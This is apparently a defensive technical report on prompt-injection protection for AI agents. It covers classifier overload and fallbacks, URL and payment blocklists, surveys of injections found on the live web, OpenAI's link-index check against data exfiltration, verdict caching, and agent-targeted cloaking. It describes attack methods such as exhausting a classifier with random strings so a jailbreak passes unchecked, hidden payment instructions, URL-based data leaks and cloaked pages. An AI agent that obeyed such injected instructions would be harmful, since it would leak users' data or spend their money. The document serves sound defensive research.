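A classifier can still be overloaded when it has extra capacity, and it can also crash. When either happens, the system has to refuse the inputs it can't classify, let them through unchecked, or use a check that needs less compute.

Refusing is safe but disruptive. If 60 unknown inputs a second reach a classifier that handles 50, the system has to refuse one unknown input in six, and nearly all of these would be harmless. This may be acceptable for dangerous subjects, where a harmful answer is far worse than a false refusal, but it would make a general chatbot very annoying to use.

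Passing inputs unchecked keeps the service running, but it lets attackers bypass the classifier. Any random string is an unknown input, so they can generate as many as they like. In this example, at a 60 percent hit rate, ten new prompts a second are enough to use up the classifier's spare capacity. An attacker could use it up with harmless random strings, then send a jailbreak that passes unchecked.

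The best compromise is usually to rely on a check that takes less compute while the verdict is pending. Similarly, when Chrome's live checks of web addresses fail, it falls back to the blocklist stored on the device. A stored list would catch almost no reworded jailbreaks, so a prompt screen should fall back to a smaller classifier.

Suppose the main classifier catches 95 percent of attacks, the fallback catches 70 percent, and the main classifier is unavailable 1 percent of the time. If attacks arrive at random, overall recall falls only to 94.75 percent. But an attacker who can overload the main classifier always faces the fallback, which catches only 70 percent of attacks. The operator should therefore test the fallback as if it were the only defence.

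The system can also limit what an input can do before it is judged. When GPT-5.6's safeguards interfere with a harmless request, OpenAI lets users in ChatGPT and Codex retry it on a less capable model. An overloaded screening system could automatically send unjudged prompts to such a model. An agent can keep reading and planning while the system holds its payments and messages, and a mail provider can deliver a message with its links disabled.

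Two simple measures make overload less likely. If several copies of the same input are waiting, the system can check one and apply the verdict to all of them, which helps when users keep resending a prompt. It can also limit how many unknown inputs each account can have in the queue, so that a flood from one account mainly delays that account. An attacker with thousands of accounts could still fill the queue.

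## Where do lists still help against prompt injection?

An indirect injection comes from an address that a blocklist can include, such as a page's URL, its domain or the account that sent an email. An attacker can reword a page as easily as a jailbreak, but the new wording has no effect if the blocklist stops agents from opening the page.

This restores much of the case for phishing blocklists, because many agents may open the same page. If 1,000 agents would open a page and a list adds it after the first 50, the list protects the other 950. To reach them, the attacker has to move the text to a new address and wait for search results, links or emails to bring agents there, which is slower than changing a sentence.

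### Injections found on the live web

Several groups have searched the public web for injections. Khodayari and colleagues used about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, along with two services that scan internet servers. Google searched several editions of the same archive and published its findings on 23 April 2026. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used the company's telemetry. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) examined only headers, the lines of technical information that a server sends before a page.

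| Search | Material | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts, plus the scanning services | Known phrases, then manual review | 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts |
| Google | Monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages | Known phrases, then a language model, then people | No count, but a 32% rise in malicious injections from November 2025 to February 2026 |
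| Unit 42 | Company telemetry, published in March 2026 | Detection of hidden and visible instructions | No total, but 12 cases described in detail |
| Andrews | Headers of 217 million responses, published in October 2026 | Search for text aimed at AI agents | 7,959 sites with such text, including 30 injection attempts |

Most of these injections were crude or harmless. Google found pranks, attempts to improve a site's standing in AI answers, and requests that AI systems stay away. It found few attempts to steal data and little sign of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. If malicious injections kept rising by 32 percent every three months, they would triple in a year, but Google doesn't say how many there were to begin with.

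Unit 42's cases were more worrying. About 14 percent of the injections in its telemetry were meant to destroy data, and others were meant to make agents buy things or send money. One scam advertisement from December 2025 contained hidden text designed to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it, though Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this working. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that Zscaler, another security company, found sites designed to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Both companies sell protection against such attacks, and their products probably encounter more malicious sites than a general web archive contains.

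The counts also depend on what researchers call an injection. Khodayari and colleagues counted 7,887 injections in headers alone, because they included every header that matched one of their phrases. Andrews found only 30 attempts among thousands of sites that address AI agents in their headers. The two studies used different data, but their definitions probably explain part of a difference this large.

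Khodayari and colleagues tested how often these injections work by asking 13 models to summarise 100 pages that contained them, with each page given in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6 percent. The rate was 0.6 percent for closed commercial models and 8 percent for small models that received the page as plain text. The test didn't cover agents with access to email or payments, which could do more damage than a summariser.

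Injections stay online much longer than phishing pages. Khodayari and colleagues looked for older copies of 9,681 affected pages in the Internet Archive. Of the copies from a year earlier, 65.8 percent already contained an injection. The median phishing site that Lee and colleagues tracked disappeared within six hours of entering a feed. A list that took a day to add an address would miss most of a typical phishing attack but could protect agents from an injected page for months.

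This comparison is somewhat too favourable to lists. A crawl is more likely to include a page that stays up for a year than one that lasts an afternoon, and many of the long-lived injections are site owners' notices to bots. Pages built to attack agents may well stay up for less time.

Another problem is that an address list can block a page whose text has been reworded only after somebody has found that page. Most of these searches started from known phrases, as did one by the security company Forcepoint, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

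### Choosing which address to block

The operator has to decide how much each entry should cover. A broader key is harder for the attacker to replace, but it usually blocks more innocent material too.

| What the list blocks | What the attacker has to replace | What else the entry may block |
|---|---|---|
| One URL | The page's address, perhaps only its last few characters | Useful material on the same page |
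| A domain | The domain and the traffic it receives | Every other page on the site |
| An email sender | The email account | Honest messages, if the attacker broke into someone's account |
| A file's hash | One character of the file | Nothing |
| A payment account | An account with a payment company | Honest payments to the same account |

Unit 42 published 16 web addresses and three payment links from its investigation. Two of the sites carried the same injection, which told agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. An agent that refused to pay that account would be safe from this theft on both sites and on any new site that used the same account.

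One of the published addresses also leads to a blog post about accessibility settings, in which the author hid an instruction for AI readers to print the word "cabbage" five million times. The instruction was a joke, and an agent that refused to open the post would lose a useful article, so each list entry should probably record how serious the injection is.

Address lists help least when the attacker writes on somebody else's site. Khodayari and colleagues found that site operators had placed about 80 percent of the injections in their data. Most of the rest were in material supplied by other people, such as job advertisements, and 1.4 percent were in comments and similar contributions. The true share from users is probably higher, because Common Crawl leaves out most social media. Blocking a whole job site because of one advertisement would be excessive, but blocking the advertisement's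 URL works only until the attacker posts another.

An email sent to only one person is even harder for a list to catch. No earlier victim could have reported the message, and the sender's address may belong to a trusted company. This attack is closer to a reworded jailbreak than to a phishing page that thousands of people visit.

### OpenAI's case against relying on input filters

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email of this kind, which outside researchers reported in 2025. It looks like routine office correspondence about a restructuring but contains instructions for the recipient's assistant to submit an employee's details to an outside service. In testing with one particular user request, the attack worked half the time.

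OpenAI argues that filters that classify incoming text as malicious or ordinary usually miss attacks this well developed. The filter would have to recognise that the story in the email is false, often without the context needed to tell. OpenAI gives no detection rates to support this. Some classifiers did well in the tests described earlier, but a believable lie written for one company could be much harder to spot than the attacks in those tests.

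OpenAI therefore tries to limit what a deceived agent can do. It compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, and the worker will sometimes believe them, so the company's software limits the size of each refund.

An attack on an agent needs a source and a sink. The source is something the attacker can use to influence the agent, such as an email. The sink is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong circumstances, such as sending data to a stranger. Input filters examine the source, where the attacker chooses every word. But the sink often involves an address, which a list can check.

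### OpenAI's link check

Opening a URL can send data as well as fetch a page. If an injection causes an agent to add the user's email address to a URL and open it, the website's owner can read the email address in the server's log. The agent may do this while loading an image or previewing a link, so the user sees nothing unusual. In *Silent Egress* (2026), a test of an agent that previewed links automatically, attacks caused unintended outgoing requests about 89 percent of the time. Safety checks on the agent's written replies missed 95 percent of the successful attacks.

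OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a defence against these leaks:

1. A crawler explores the public web and records the URLs it finds in an index. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When an agent is about to load a URL automatically, the system looks for that exact URL in the index.
3. If the URL is there, the agent loads it.
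4. If not, the system treats the URL as unverified. It either tells the agent to try another website or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. The user can then decide whether to open it.

The check works because the crawler has no access to the conversation. An attacker can publish as many URLs as they like, but they can't put the user's secret in one beforehand because they don't know it. Like the domain name in phishing detection, the index is evidence that the attacker can't forge by rewriting a page.

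Checking URLs against an index also makes the main weakness of exact keys useful. If an injection adds even one character of private data to a URL, it normally no longer matches the index, so the agent can't open it automatically.

OpenAI considered a list of trusted websites and rejected it as insufficient for two reasons. Many legitimate sites have links that redirect visitors elsewhere, so a URL could start on a trusted domain and end on the attacker's server. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings about ordinary sites, which could teach people to click through warnings without reading them.

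The exact-URL check will still interrupt some harmless browsing. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a car search link that includes the user's city. The link is useful because it contains this personal information, but it may not be in any index. If a site's owner asks OpenAI not to catalogue the site, ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link there.

OpenAI doesn't say what share of links match its index, but *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. The researchers requested pages from popular websites under various names. About 20 percent of the sites refused a program that called itself OpenAI's search crawler but was otherwise identical to one that called itself Chrome. The real crawler can probably reach more of these sites, because they can verify its network address.

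Small leaks also remain possible. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post by a security researcher who reported the problem to OpenAI in 2023, calls the check a significant improvement but not a complete solution. Even if every URL is public, an agent can reveal the answer to a yes-or-no question by visiting one of two URLs. The post suggests stopping an agent from visiting the same URL repeatedly in one session, which would make longer leaks harder.

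Other restrictions depend on where a link came from or limit outgoing requests more broadly. Willison (2026) describes an attack that extracted a user's name, home city and employer through Anthropic's web-fetching tool. Anthropic responded by preventing the tool from following links in pages it had fetched. OpenAI has introduced an optional Lockdown Mode that limits outgoing requests. Such rules should stop more leaks than an index check, but an agent that can't follow links is much less useful for research.

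None of these measures shows that a page's content is safe. OpenAI acknowledges that a page that passes its check may still contain misleading or harmful instructions. The Common Crawl injections were all on pages that a public crawler had reached, so the URLs of poisoned pages could easily be in OpenAI's index too. About 1,500 of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found tried to manipulate reputations, for example by making an AI system recommend a product. That attack can succeed without the agent opening another link.

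### When a safe page changes

A screen that has judged a page safe can store the verdict under the page's address, but the owner can add an injection afterwards. The simplest precaution is an expiry time. If agents visit at random at an average rate of *v* visits an hour and each verdict lasts *T* hours, one check serves an average of *vT* further visits, so

hit rate = *vT*/(1 + *vT*)

With ten visits an hour and a 24-hour expiry, the hit rate is 99.6 percent. But if the attacker changes the page just after the check, about 240 visits will get the outdated verdict. A one-hour expiry reduces that to ten and still gives a hit rate of 91 percent. A ten-minute expiry reduces it to fewer than two on average, but the hit rate falls to 62.5 percent.

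The alternative is to store the verdict under a hash of the text the agent read, so that any change to the text triggers a new check.

| Situation | Expiry time on the address | Hash of the text read |
|---|---|---|
| The owner adds an injection | Agents read it unchecked until the verdict expires | The new text goes to the classifier |
| The page changes harmlessly | The old verdict still applies, correctly | The classifier checks the page again for no benefit |
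| The classifier wrongly passed an injection | The mistake lasts until the verdict expires | The mistake lasts until the text or the classifier changes |
| The site shows the agent a different page | The safe verdict may apply to a page that nobody checked | The different text goes to the classifier |

The hash is safer, but trivial changes to a page often cause unnecessary checks. Chen and colleagues note that comparing pages byte by byte would flag most of the web. Hashing only the main article would produce more matches.

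Hashing only the visible article would be dangerous if the agent also reads the rest of the page. About 87 percent of the injections found by Khodayari and colleagues were invisible to a human visitor, often because they were in headers, comments or metadata. An attacker could add one of these without changing the visible article or its hash. The screen should therefore hash everything the model receives. If the software strips comments and metadata first, the hash can leave them out too.

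Unit 42 found a page that assembled its hidden instructions only after a delay, when an initial scan would probably have finished. A hash computed when the page first loads would miss those instructions, so the screen has to hash the text when it goes to the model.

It makes more sense to store harmful verdicts under a page's address and safe ones under its hash. If a blocklist stored the hash of a poisoned page, the attacker could escape it by changing one character.

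Harmful entries should still expire or be rechecked regularly. When Khodayari and colleagues returned in January 2026 to injections in the HTML elements of pages, 34 percent were gone, sometimes because a listing had closed or someone had removed the text. A blocklist from October 2025 would still have blocked those pages.

### Cloaking aimed at agents

Some sites can detect an AI agent and show it a different page from the one a person would see. Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, tested this with a small internal website that looked like ordinary technical documentation to people. When a coding agent visited, the site instead showed it a page requesting a secret stored on the user's computer. The attack succeeded with all three 2025 models tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but the test was too small to give a reliable success rate.

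Cloaking can also mislead an agent without giving it any instructions. SPLX's *OpenAI's new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (October 2025) describes test sites that served one page to people and another to AI crawlers. CyberScoop reports that one site belonged to a fictional designer and that the AI version was full of negative comments about the designer's work. A classifier that detects injected commands might not flag that page.

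Chen and colleagues measured how common this is on the web. In October 2026, they visited 4,705 popular sites with two programs that were identical except that one identified itself as ChatGPT's fetcher and the other as Chrome. About 74 percent of the sites sent both the same page, 21 percent refused the AI fetcher, and 5 percent sent it something different. Most of the differences had innocent causes, such as a simpler version of the page for automated visitors.

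The study found only four sites with text addressed to AI systems that browsers didn't receive. Two served documentation for coding agents, and one added an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, inserted a bank's sponsored material into the AI version. None was trying to steal data, but an attacker's site is unlikely to be among the most popular on the web. The requests also came from ordinary network addresses, so the study could have missed sites that recognise agents by AI companies' published addresses.

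Even rare cloaking is a problem for a list that covers every agent, because the scanner used to build the list may see only the harmless page, as with phishing. The most direct solution is to classify the copy of the page that the agent received.

The agent could also fetch the page again as an ordinary browser and look for text that appears only in the first copy. Chen and colleagues recommend this for services that answer questions from the web. Their full method fetches each page several times as a browser to account for normal variation. It detected 97 percent of the changes they planted on test pages and wrongly flagged about 1 percent of sites. It took about a minute and 18 requests per page, partly because they were testing many identities, so a live agent would need a shorter version.

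An agent that finds a cloaked injection can help protect others by reporting the text it received along with the address. Such evidence made Google far more likely to block the cloaked phishing sites in *PhishTime*. An agent could attach the text automatically, but its software would first have to remove any private information about the user.
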